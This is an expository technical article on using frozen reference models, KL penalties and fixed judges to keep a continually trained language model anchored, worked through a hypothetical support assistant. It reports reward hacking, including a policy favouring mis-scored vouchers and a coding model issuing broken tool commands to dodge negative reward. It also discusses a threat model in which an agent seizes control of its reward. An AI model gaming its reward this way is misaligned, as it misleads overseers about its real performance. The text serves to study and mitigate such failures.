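# Frozen Reference Models and Fixed Judges as Anchors for a Learning Policy

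## What is held fixed, and why

A language model that keeps learning after its designers have approved it can drift into behaviour they never approved. Some safeguards keep another component, called an anchor, fixed while the model changes, and compare, score or check the model against it. An anchor may be an earlier copy of the model, a network that scores the model's outputs, or an evaluator that decides which changes are deployed.

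### The training loop

The model in training is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for such models as a cycle of three stages. In Generation, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. In Assessment, an evaluator turns those responses into feedback, usually a number called the reward. In Training, an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with high rewards more probable. The updated policy then begins the next round. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in this cycle.

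The cycle can continue after release. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that each round collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result and deploys it, all in about five hours.

The hurry comes from the usual update rule, which needs on-policy data, meaning outputs that the current policy produced itself. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, once the weights have moved, the existing samples come from the previous policy, and the only way to get fresh ones is to deploy the new model and observe it. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people who train on preference data also use "on-policy" more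 loosely, for anything generated by the same version of a model.

The next example is a hypothetical customer-support assistant that answers live chats and retrains on them every week. Its figures below are also invented, but real systems come close to this. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) covers a support agent that its developers trained by reinforcement learning and then monitored in service for about five weeks, and *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a continuous-improvement loop for customer support.

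### How preferences become a score

People are too slow to grade all of the assistant's replies, so engineers commonly use a reward model instead, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They usually build one from a language model by adding a small output layer that turns the model's final internal state into a score.

The training data are comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which was better. They chose comparisons because people in some domains find them easier to give than absolute marks. To get from choices to scores they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Suppose responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. The probability that a person prefers A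 is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Say a customer asks where her refund is. Reply A looks up the order and gives a date, and the reward model scores it 2.0. Reply B apologises at length and scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 people in 100 would pick A.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until such predictions match the choices people made. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.20 and the correction to the score difference is small. If she picked B, the loss is 1.70 and the correction is between four and five times as large. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes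 make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. This assumption lowers the 0.82 to 0.79.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result and the absolute level is arbitrary. Two reward models fitted separately may not share a zero point, which matters if one is swapped for the other.

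Instead of training a scorer, a team can prompt an existing language model to grade outputs. A typical prompt, which Lambert reproduces from an early chat benchmark, contains a question and two answers, with instructions to ignore the answers' order and length and give a verdict in a fixed format. "Judge" can mean any automatic evaluator of outputs, but in recent work it nearly always means a language model prompted this way. The evaluator in *Agent-in-the-Loop* combines both approaches. It uses a small language model fine-tuned on support experts' pairwise preferences, along with GPT-4 under seven different prompts, each of which produces a yes or no on helpfulness.

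"Critic" is a more ambiguous term. In reinforcement learning it usually means a network that predicts, from a partial response, how much more reward the current policy will earn by continuing. That expected reward changes whenever the policy changes, so training has to update this value critic along with the policy, and the critic cannot serve as an anchor. In other papers a critic is a model that writes feedback on an attempt. Engineers can freeze this kind of critic or keep training it.

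### Three roles for an anchor

An anchor can limit how far the policy moves. For this the support team keeps the checkpoint it approved in January and uses it as a reference model. During training the reference model writes nothing. It reads each reply that the assistant has produced and computes the probability it would have given to the same tokens. The standard measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

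$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the January checkpoint offers a refund in half of all disputed cases and passes the other half to a human, while the March policy offers a refund in 90% and passes on 10%. The divergence of March from January is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if the two behaved identically. It is also lopsided: January measured from March comes to 0.51.

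A penalty on this quantity keeps the assistant near its January behaviour, but it contains no information about which changes are improvements. A more generous refund habit adds 0.37 nats whether it is an improvement or a blunder.

The scorer, which is the reward model or judge that grades each reply, determines the direction in which the policy changes. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests code edits, is a small example. In the simplified reward that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain set out, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which simplifies to p − 0.25. A policy that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. That threshold follows from the reward values, without anyone programming it into the policy. The support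 assistant's reward model works the same way on a larger scale, and whatever it scores highly will become more frequent, intended or not.

The remaining role is a gate. After the weekly training run, the team uses a fixed set of test conversations to decide whether the candidate replaces the version now in service. Jackson and colleagues likewise run each new Composer checkpoint through evaluation suites before deploying it. Other update gates act earlier, filtering which experience the policy may learn from. A gate can block a bad update, but it gives the optimizer no information about what a good one would look like.

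One frozen judge could both provide the training reward and evaluate the trained policy, but this is a questionable choice. The optimizer has already raised the policy's score under that judge, so a pass from the same judge is weak evidence that the policy is good. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, therefore advises researchers to test a trained policy on independent measures as well as on the reward model that trained it.

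### Why designers freeze the anchor

Originally, the reward model kept learning while the policy trained. In the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, people compared new clips throughout training, and the reward model learned from their answers. The policy's objective therefore kept changing, and they chose their learning algorithms partly for robustness to this. In the setup that Besta and colleagues describe for language models, the reward model and the reference model are both frozen, so the optimizer has one stationary objective. Frozen models also take less compute and memory, since they need no gradients or optimizer state.

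The best-known argument for freezing is that it keeps scores comparable. If someone changed the two numbers in the Tab reward to 0.5 and −0.5 halfway through the year, a shown suggestion would earn p − 0.5 on average, a quarter of a point less than before, even though the model had not changed. A language-model judge can cause the same problem without anyone on the team changing it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that a judge behind a vendor's interface may change version or prompt without notice, so a falling score could mean either a worse product or a different judge. The paper's remedy is to have the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items with human labels. The product cannot affect those items, so any change in their scores comes from the judge.

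A changed judge can also do worse than shift everything up or down. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, model the score that judge version $v$ gives to item $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^{\top} z(x) + b_v\big),$$

where $z(x)$ holds the judge's assessments of $x$ on several criteria, $w_v$ weights those criteria, $b_v$ is an offset and $g_v$ is an increasing function that produces the final mark. If only the offset moves, the order of the replies survives and a recalibration repairs the scale. If the weights move, say from courtesy towards accuracy, some pairs of replies trade places. No formula applied to the old scores can recover the new order, because two replies that once tied may now differ, and the team has to score everything again. And if $g_v$ flattens out, nearly every reply gets the same mark and there is nothing left to recalibrate.

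More than the network's weights must be held fixed. The survey on reward models counts rubrics, prompts, thresholds and aggregation methods as parts of the reward function, and recommends versioning them together with the model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that fixing a judge's version removes variation from version changes but not the run-to-run noise in its verdicts, so the verdicts are comparable only up to that noise.

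Another reason is that the policy cannot influence a frozen standard. Suppose the support team retrained its reward model every month on customers' ratings of the assistant's own chats. If the assistant had begun handing out vouchers, customers would rate those chats highly, the next reward model would score vouchers higher, and the assistant would hand out more. Freezing the reward model breaks this loop, but it does not protect everything around the reward model. Cursor's pipeline at first discarded any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool. According to Jackson and colleagues, the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. A frozen scorer would not have helped, because those attempts were discarded before scoring.

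Finally, a team can measure drift only against a fixed point. Suppose the team's gate compares each candidate with last week's version and tolerates a loss of half a point. Twenty candidates in a row can pass and leave the assistant ten points worse than it was at the start. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that passing a gate with a tolerance does not prove steady improvement. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) recommends tracking the distance from both the previous policy and a stable reference.

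### The cost, and what freezing leaves free to change

A fixed standard keeps its mistakes throughout training. The fine-tuned evaluator in *Agent-in-the-Loop* agrees with the experts' annotations about 80% of the time. If it is frozen, its disagreements with them continue to shape the assistant's training. These errors do not simply average out as noise would, because an optimizer favours whatever scores well, including replies that score well by mistake. With enough optimization, the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which is called overoptimization. The case for updating the standard is already in Christiano and colleagues' paper: fresh human comparisons can correct a weakness in the reward model after the policy has started to exploit it.

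A frozen judge also doesn't learn anything new. If the company shortens its refund window in March, a judge trained in January will keep rewarding the old answer. Its scores can become wrong even if the replies stay the same, because the right answer has changed.

A frozen judge can also become less accurate when the facts have not changed. Freezing fixes the function that maps text to scores, but the accuracy of that function depends on which texts it reads. For example, a judge might be right on 95% of replies of the kind it was trained on and on 60% of replies of an unfamiliar kind. If the unfamiliar kind makes up 5% of traffic, the judge is right about 93% of the time. If that share rises to half, the judge is right 77.5% of the time, though its weights have not changed. This difference between the data an evaluator learned from and the data it now has to judge is called distribution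 shift.

Sometimes the shift comes from the environment. *EvoHIL* (2026), a paper on robot learning, considers how a change in visual appearance at deployment corrupts the output of a fixed model that recognises success from images. In a learning system, changes in the policy also cause a shift. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the reward model and the policy start from the same distribution of responses and training then moves the policy's responses away from it. The training that the anchor supervises therefore also makes the anchor less accurate.

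Li's labelled items would not catch this, because they reveal only changes in the judge. This judge has not changed, so apart from noise it will give the items the same marks in September as in January, even if it is misgrading half of the live chats. To find out, the support team must have people label the assistant's current replies and compare those labels with the judge's scores.

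## Penalising distance from a frozen reference model

The support team wants its assistant to earn higher scores from the reward model while staying near the checkpoint it approved in January. The usual training objective puts both aims into one formula. Let $\pi$ be the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference model, $x$ a prompt and $y$ a response. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

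The first term is the average reward. The second penalises distance from the reference model, and the coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat. At β = 0 the reference model has no influence, and at a very high β the policy can hardly move away from it.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the best possible policy has an exact formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write it as

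$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In words: take the probability that the reference model gives to each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by Z so that the results add up to one. To check that no other policy does better, rearrange the formula into $r(y)=\beta\log Z+\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ and substitute this for the reward in the objective. The reference terms cancel, which leaves

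$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its best value, zero, exactly when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory.

Suppose a customer asks about a late refund, and the assistant can pass her to a human, look up the refund date, or offer a voucher she did not ask for. The voucher is worth nothing to her, so it should score 0, but the reward model gives it 5.

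| Reply | Reference model | Score | Best policy at β = 5 | Best policy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes her to a human | 70% | 0 | 64.7% | 23.5% |
| Gives the refund date | 29% | 1 | 32.8% | 26.5% |
| Offers a voucher | 1% | 5 (mistaken) | 2.5% | 49.9% |
| Average score | 0.34 | | 0.45 | 2.76 |
| Average true reward | 0.29 | | 0.33 | 0.27 |

At β = 5 the assistant improves slightly and the mistake does little harm. At β = 1 the average score is eight times the reference model's, but the customer is worse off than she was in January. However, a high β also limits useful changes. If the reward model had scored the voucher correctly, β = 1 would have raised the useful reply to 53%, and β = 5 only to 33%. The right β depends on how badly the reward model errs, which the team does not know in advance.

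The reward appears in the formula only as r/β. Switching to a reward model whose scores are spread twice as widely therefore has the same effect as halving β, even if both models rank the replies in the same order.

### How training applies the penalty to tokens

Calculating the divergence exactly would take a sum over every possible response, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls intractable for language models. Engineers estimate it from responses that the policy has just written. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the charge for token t as

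$$\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is the prompt together with the tokens already written.

The reward model usually scores a response once, at the end, while this penalty applies to every token. If the assistant gives the word "voucher" a probability of 0.9 and the January checkpoint gives it 0.3, the penalty for writing it is β × ln 3, or about 1.1β. The penalty is negative when the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does. Over many samples from the policy, the positive penalties outweigh the negative ones, and their average is β times the KL divergence.

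Early systems subtracted the penalty from the reward. As *A Comedy of Estimators* recounts, some later ones put it into the loss function, where it is easy to get wrong. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) warns that differentiating the log-ratio on fixed sampled tokens does not generally give the gradient of the KL divergence. The reference model's log-probability does not depend on the policy's weights, so its derivative is zero. That leaves only the gradient of log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. A team that made this mistake could log a plausible KL figure at every step even though the penalty did not, on average, pull the policy toward the reference model.

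Training often also compares the policy with a second model, a recent copy of the policy that the system keeps refreshing. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses this copy to limit how much a single update can change the policy. This slows the policy's drift but does not limit the total change over many updates.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes's rule. The reference model gives the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Choosing β therefore means deciding how much to trust each point of reward. At β = 1, the voucher's mistaken score counts as evidence of 148 to 1 for that reply over passing the customer to a human, compared with 2.7 to 1 at β = 5.

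This reading explains why the penalty would be useful even with a perfect reward model. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite translation, summarisation and dialogue systems in which training on reward alone made the text less fluent and less varied. With the penalty, responses with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

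However, mistakes in the reward scores and faults in the reference model both carry over into the posterior. If the January checkpoint is rude in 2% of replies, and the reward model scores rude replies three points below all others, the best policy is rude in 0.1% of replies at β = 1 and 1.1% at β = 5. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that, near the optimum, a team using any penalty must give up some of its penalised reward to make bad outputs rarer still. In that paper's experiments, the effect appeared at a penalty coefficient of 10, while coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty.

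Korbak and colleagues also concede that the Bayesian account offers little help in choosing β. It does not explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in earlier experiments.

### Why rare behaviour costs so little

The KL divergence is an average, weighted by how often the policy produces each response, so a behaviour that stays uncommon adds little to it. Suppose the January checkpoint would ask a customer to e-mail her card number once in a million replies. Training raises this to once in a hundred and leaves everything else in proportion. The divergence is

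$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.092-0.010=0.082\ \text{nats}.$$

The earlier change in the assistant's refund habits, from half of disputed cases to 90%, produced a divergence of 0.37 nats, more than four times as much. Starting from one in a billion instead of one in a million would raise the divergence only to 0.15 nats, because it depends on the logarithm of the starting probability. Averaging over prompts lowers the divergence further. If one prompt in a thousand triggers the request and the policy then makes it every time, the divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts is 0.014. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observe more generally that a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with only a small KL divergence.

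Whether training makes such a change depends on the reward. Under the formula for π*, a reply's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred when it scores about 9.2β higher than the other replies. That gap would take a gross scoring error at β = 1, but an error of less than one point is enough at β = 0.1.

It therefore matters how large the scoring errors get among very rare responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward U, the score used in training, into the true reward V and an error X, so that U = V + X. It then classifies the error by its distribution over responses from the reference model. The error is light-tailed if the chance of it exceeding t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, as it does for a bell curve. It is heavy-tailed if that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with financial returns.

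Suppose the chance of an error above t points is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. The reference model then makes an error above 1,000 points once in a billion responses. A policy that does so once in a hundred responses gains more than 10 points of average reward and is 0.15 nats from the reference model. A policy that makes errors above 100,000 points once in ten thousand responses also gains more than 10 points, at a distance of only 0.0024 nats. Aiming for even larger errors, proportionally less often, keeps the gain above 10 points and makes the distance as small as one likes. If the chance were $e^{-t}$, which is light-tailed, either policy would be about 10 nats from the reference model.

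Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If the heavy tail comes from errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward of such a policy approaches a level no higher than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

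The theorem shows that such policies exist, but a training run may not find one. Kwa and colleagues think that simply maximising the penalised objective would probably increase reward and KL together, which could leave room for true improvement. They worry more about setups that cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target. A bounded reward, such as a mark from 1 to 10, rules out the construction. Bounded rewards do not suit every task, since a trading agent with clipped rewards could receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

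They show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, lowering β raises the expected true reward without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and it seems to fail in practice. Their counterexample is a scorer that is right on average at every level of quality, but noisy on middling responses and exact on very good and very bad ones. Selecting for extremely high scores then favours middling responses whose scores were inflated by noise, so true quality ends up no better than average.

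Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores on random text and on text from a chat model looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. A direct search for high-scoring text found a string so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Yet real training against reward models leads to overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors depend on quality, though they say a better search might find heavy tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

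### When the reference model is an imitation

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reference model may itself be the weak point. The support team trusts its experienced staff, but a base language model only approximates them, because it is a network trained to predict what people write.

A policy can diverge widely from the staff even when its divergence from the imitation and the staff's divergence from the imitation are both small. Suppose the staff never insult a customer, and the imitation does so in 0.5% of replies. The divergence of the staff from the imitation, which imitation training keeps small, is then 0.005 nats. A policy that matches the imitation, including the insults, has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the staff.

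Their main theorem concerns situations that have never come up before. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the staff behave and gives more initial weight to shorter programs. Any hypothesis that has predicted the staff well can be extended with a clause saying that, once event E happens, they do whatever maximises the reward. If the clause adds Δ bits to the program, the new hypothesis starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. Switching to that behaviour adds at most about Δ bits in total to the policy's distance from the imitator. If Δ were 100, that would be 69 nats, however long the policy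 kept running.

Δ depends on how briefly one can describe the reward function and the event, along with a technical term and a small constant. It does not include the amount of training data directly. With more data, more simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The conclusion is alarming only if near-maximal reward is a bad outcome. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, because a capable agent could secure its reward by taking control of whatever provides it.

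No one can build the ideal imitator, so the experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as the reference model. The policy played a teacher and Mixtral also played the student. The policy earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. A fixed KL penalty per token was hard to tune, because the policy either failed to start learning or found a good strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty. The experiment therefore used a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token transcript.

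With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and once both sides are silent, staying silent adds almost no divergence. The policy used most of its budget in the first few turns. With 10 nats, it learned to do this some of the time. In GPT-3.5's comparisons of transcripts, the untrained model beat the 20-nat policy in 89% of pairs and the 10-nat policy in 85%. Silence was no less frequent in longer transcripts, even though the same budget allowed fewer nats per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

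This is evidence for part of the theory, because the policy found a simple pattern that the imitation had not ruled out, incurring only a small penalty. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment did not confirm that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple in general. A silent teacher is also very different from an agent that seizes control of its reward. The reference model was a raw base model, whereas the support team's January checkpoint has had further training and testing, which should have removed some bad habits in familiar situations. But those tests could not have covered event E.

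Their proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible hypothesis about the staff, rather than an average over the hypotheses. If even one of these hypotheses gives an action zero probability, so does the imitator, and no policy with a finite divergence from it can take that action. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. With high probability, a policy that stays near this imitator is at least as near to the staff. But computing the imitator exactly is infeasible, and Cohen and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to approximate it well.

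### Other measures of distance

Replacing the KL divergence with another measure can make matters worse. The KL divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action that the reference model never takes. Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability, so giving such an action 1% increases the distance very little. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are the reward-maximising ones, even when the reference model is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

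The chi-squared divergence is harsher on rare behaviour:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}-1.$$

It comes to 0.64 for the assistant's changed refund habits and about 100 for the card-number request, whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a hundred. The KL divergence had ranked these two changes in the opposite order.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect this measure to the quality of the scorer. They call a proxy reward r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy's. The voucher example fits this definition. The scores' correlation with the true reward is 0.65 on the January checkpoint's replies and −0.47 on those of the best policy at β = 1.

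Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the gains over the reference policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Their guarantee is then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

This works because a proxy with correlation r consists of a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that does not, and a change of policy can increase the remainder by at most the square root of χ². In the voucher example at β = 5, the proxy gain of 0.17 exceeds the deduction of 0.14, so the true reward must have improved. At β = 1, the gain is 3.72 and the deduction is 3.75, so the formula no longer guarantees an improvement, and the true reward fell. To use the formula, a team must estimate r by measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. *Robust Optimization for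 Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise differences in occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. The usual penalty compares only the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. If the assistant wrongly closes a customer's account and then behaves exactly as the January checkpoint would with a closed account, the usual penalty counts one deviation. The occupancy penalty also counts every later step, because the January checkpoint would seldom have been in that situation.

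They tested the idea on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and a language model trained on human preferences. Occupancy penalties gave a higher true reward than action penalties in all four, and the chi-squared version was less sensitive to the choice of coefficient. However, the method needs another trained network to estimate the divergence, and that network can also be wrong. Measuring occupancy is also not enough on its own, since the heavy-tail result of Kwa and colleagues also applies to a KL penalty on occupancy.

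A similar proposal exists for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for π* so that the reward difference between two responses equals β times the difference in their log-ratios against the reference model. Training can then fit those log-ratios directly to people's choices, with the frozen reference model still in the loss. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty implicit in DPO is too weak to prevent overoptimization when the preference data cover only some of the possible responses. They add a chi-squared penalty by changing one line of the loss. Assuming that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, they prove that the resulting policy competes with the best policy that the data cover well.

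### What the penalty does in experiments

The most direct test of the penalty is from Gao and colleagues. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They trained a smaller proxy reward model on its verdicts, optimised policies against the proxy, and tracked both scores. (Their scaling laws for how the two diverge belong to a later section.)

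They varied the KL penalty using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping the training early. It raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They set the penalty to zero for their other experiments.

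Gao and colleagues also say they saw some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. PPO's own limit on the size of each update was active throughout, so even the runs without a penalty were restrained. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL threshold. But early stopping is not a real substitute for a penalty when an assistant retrains every week, because training never ends and a penalty at least gives the policy a point where it can settle.

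Later experiments differ on how much the penalty helps, partly because they measure different things. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained coding models on their own certainty, with no outside scorer, and compared a penalty coefficient of 0.005 with no penalty. This kind of reward tends to make responses shorter and less varied, and the penalty moderately slowed that collapse in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. By contrast, *A Comedy of Estimators* cites recent work that argues for omitting the penalty, to let the policy explore further and to save the memory a reference model uses.

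In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on general questions and programming problems. With a standard KL penalty, the divergence and the reward both levelled off early. With no constraint, the reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly as the divergence shot up and the output degenerated.

Their alternative still uses the frozen model, but to rewrite each of the policy's responses with as few corrections as possible. The policy then learns from the rewritten version. The frozen model leaves sound responses unchanged, so the constraint has almost no effect until a response needs correcting. In their runs, the reward kept rising and training stayed stable. In a separate comparison on four code-generation benchmarks, a model trained this way scored on average 31% higher, in relative terms, than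 one trained with DAPO, a recent reinforcement-learning method.

However, these results provide little evidence about mistaken rewards, because Ma and colleagues discard any correction that does not score higher than the original response. If the support team used this method, the frozen model might well remove the unwanted voucher, but the corrected reply would score 1 where the original scored 5, so the policy would never learn from the correction.

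## Keeping, replacing or dropping the old checkpoint

By autumn, the support assistant has trained on dozens of weekly batches, and the penalty still penalizes every difference from the January checkpoint, including the improvements the team wanted. The team can keep the January checkpoint as the reference model, replace it with a newer one, or remove the penalty.

### Why long training stalls

Suppose the January checkpoint answers a certain question usefully 10% of the time. A useful reply scores 1, any other reply scores 0, and β is 0.5. Training raises the probability of whichever reply has the higher value of

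$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, call the KL-adjusted reward. At the start the policy equals the reference model, the logarithm is zero, and the useful reply leads by a full point. By the time the assistant gives it 30% of the time, the lead has shrunk to 0.33. At 45% the lead is zero and learning stops, although more than half of the replies are still useless.

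*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) describes a similar slowdown in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained at NVIDIA. As training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss, and the updates shrank.

Long responses can increase the penalty further. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, points out that PPO adds up the penalty over all the tokens in a response, which may discourage long answers. At 0.01 nats per token, the penalty is 1β for a reply of 100 tokens and 300β for a chain of reasoning with 30,000 tokens. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, puts the penalty in the loss function instead of the reward.

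### Hard resets

The simplest remedy is to copy the current policy and make the copy the new reference model. In the example, a reset at 45% restores the full one-point lead. Training then levels off at 86%, and a second reset lets it rise to 98% before it levels off again.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The first reinforcement-learning stage of R1 used the same interval. A policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* presents these resets as a way to balance room to explore with stable training. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but that gain reflects the whole training method, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the resets.

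Liu and colleagues reset the reference model when scores on a validation set fell or stopped improving. When they extended their first run without a reset, its scores on competitive programming dropped sharply. A reset restored progress with the other settings unchanged. Later runs included further resets and added new training data, a penalty for responses that never ended, more samples per problem and finally a longer context window. Over eight runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, the model improved by 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model had often put its answers inside the wrong tags.

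It is hard to tell how much the new reference model contributed, because each reset also cleared the optimizer's state (the running averages of past gradients that shape the next update) and no experiment separated the two changes. The team also tuned its interventions using a validation set that included parts of the final evaluation benchmarks.

The size of β raises another doubt. Liu and colleagues used 0.0001, and at that rate the reward of 1 for a correct answer would offset a penalty of 10,000 nats. A policy is unlikely to have stalled because it had reached the best trade-off between reward and distance. The way they estimated the divergence may be a better explanation. For each token, both NVIDIA and DeepSeek use

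$$\rho-\log\rho-1,\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}.$$

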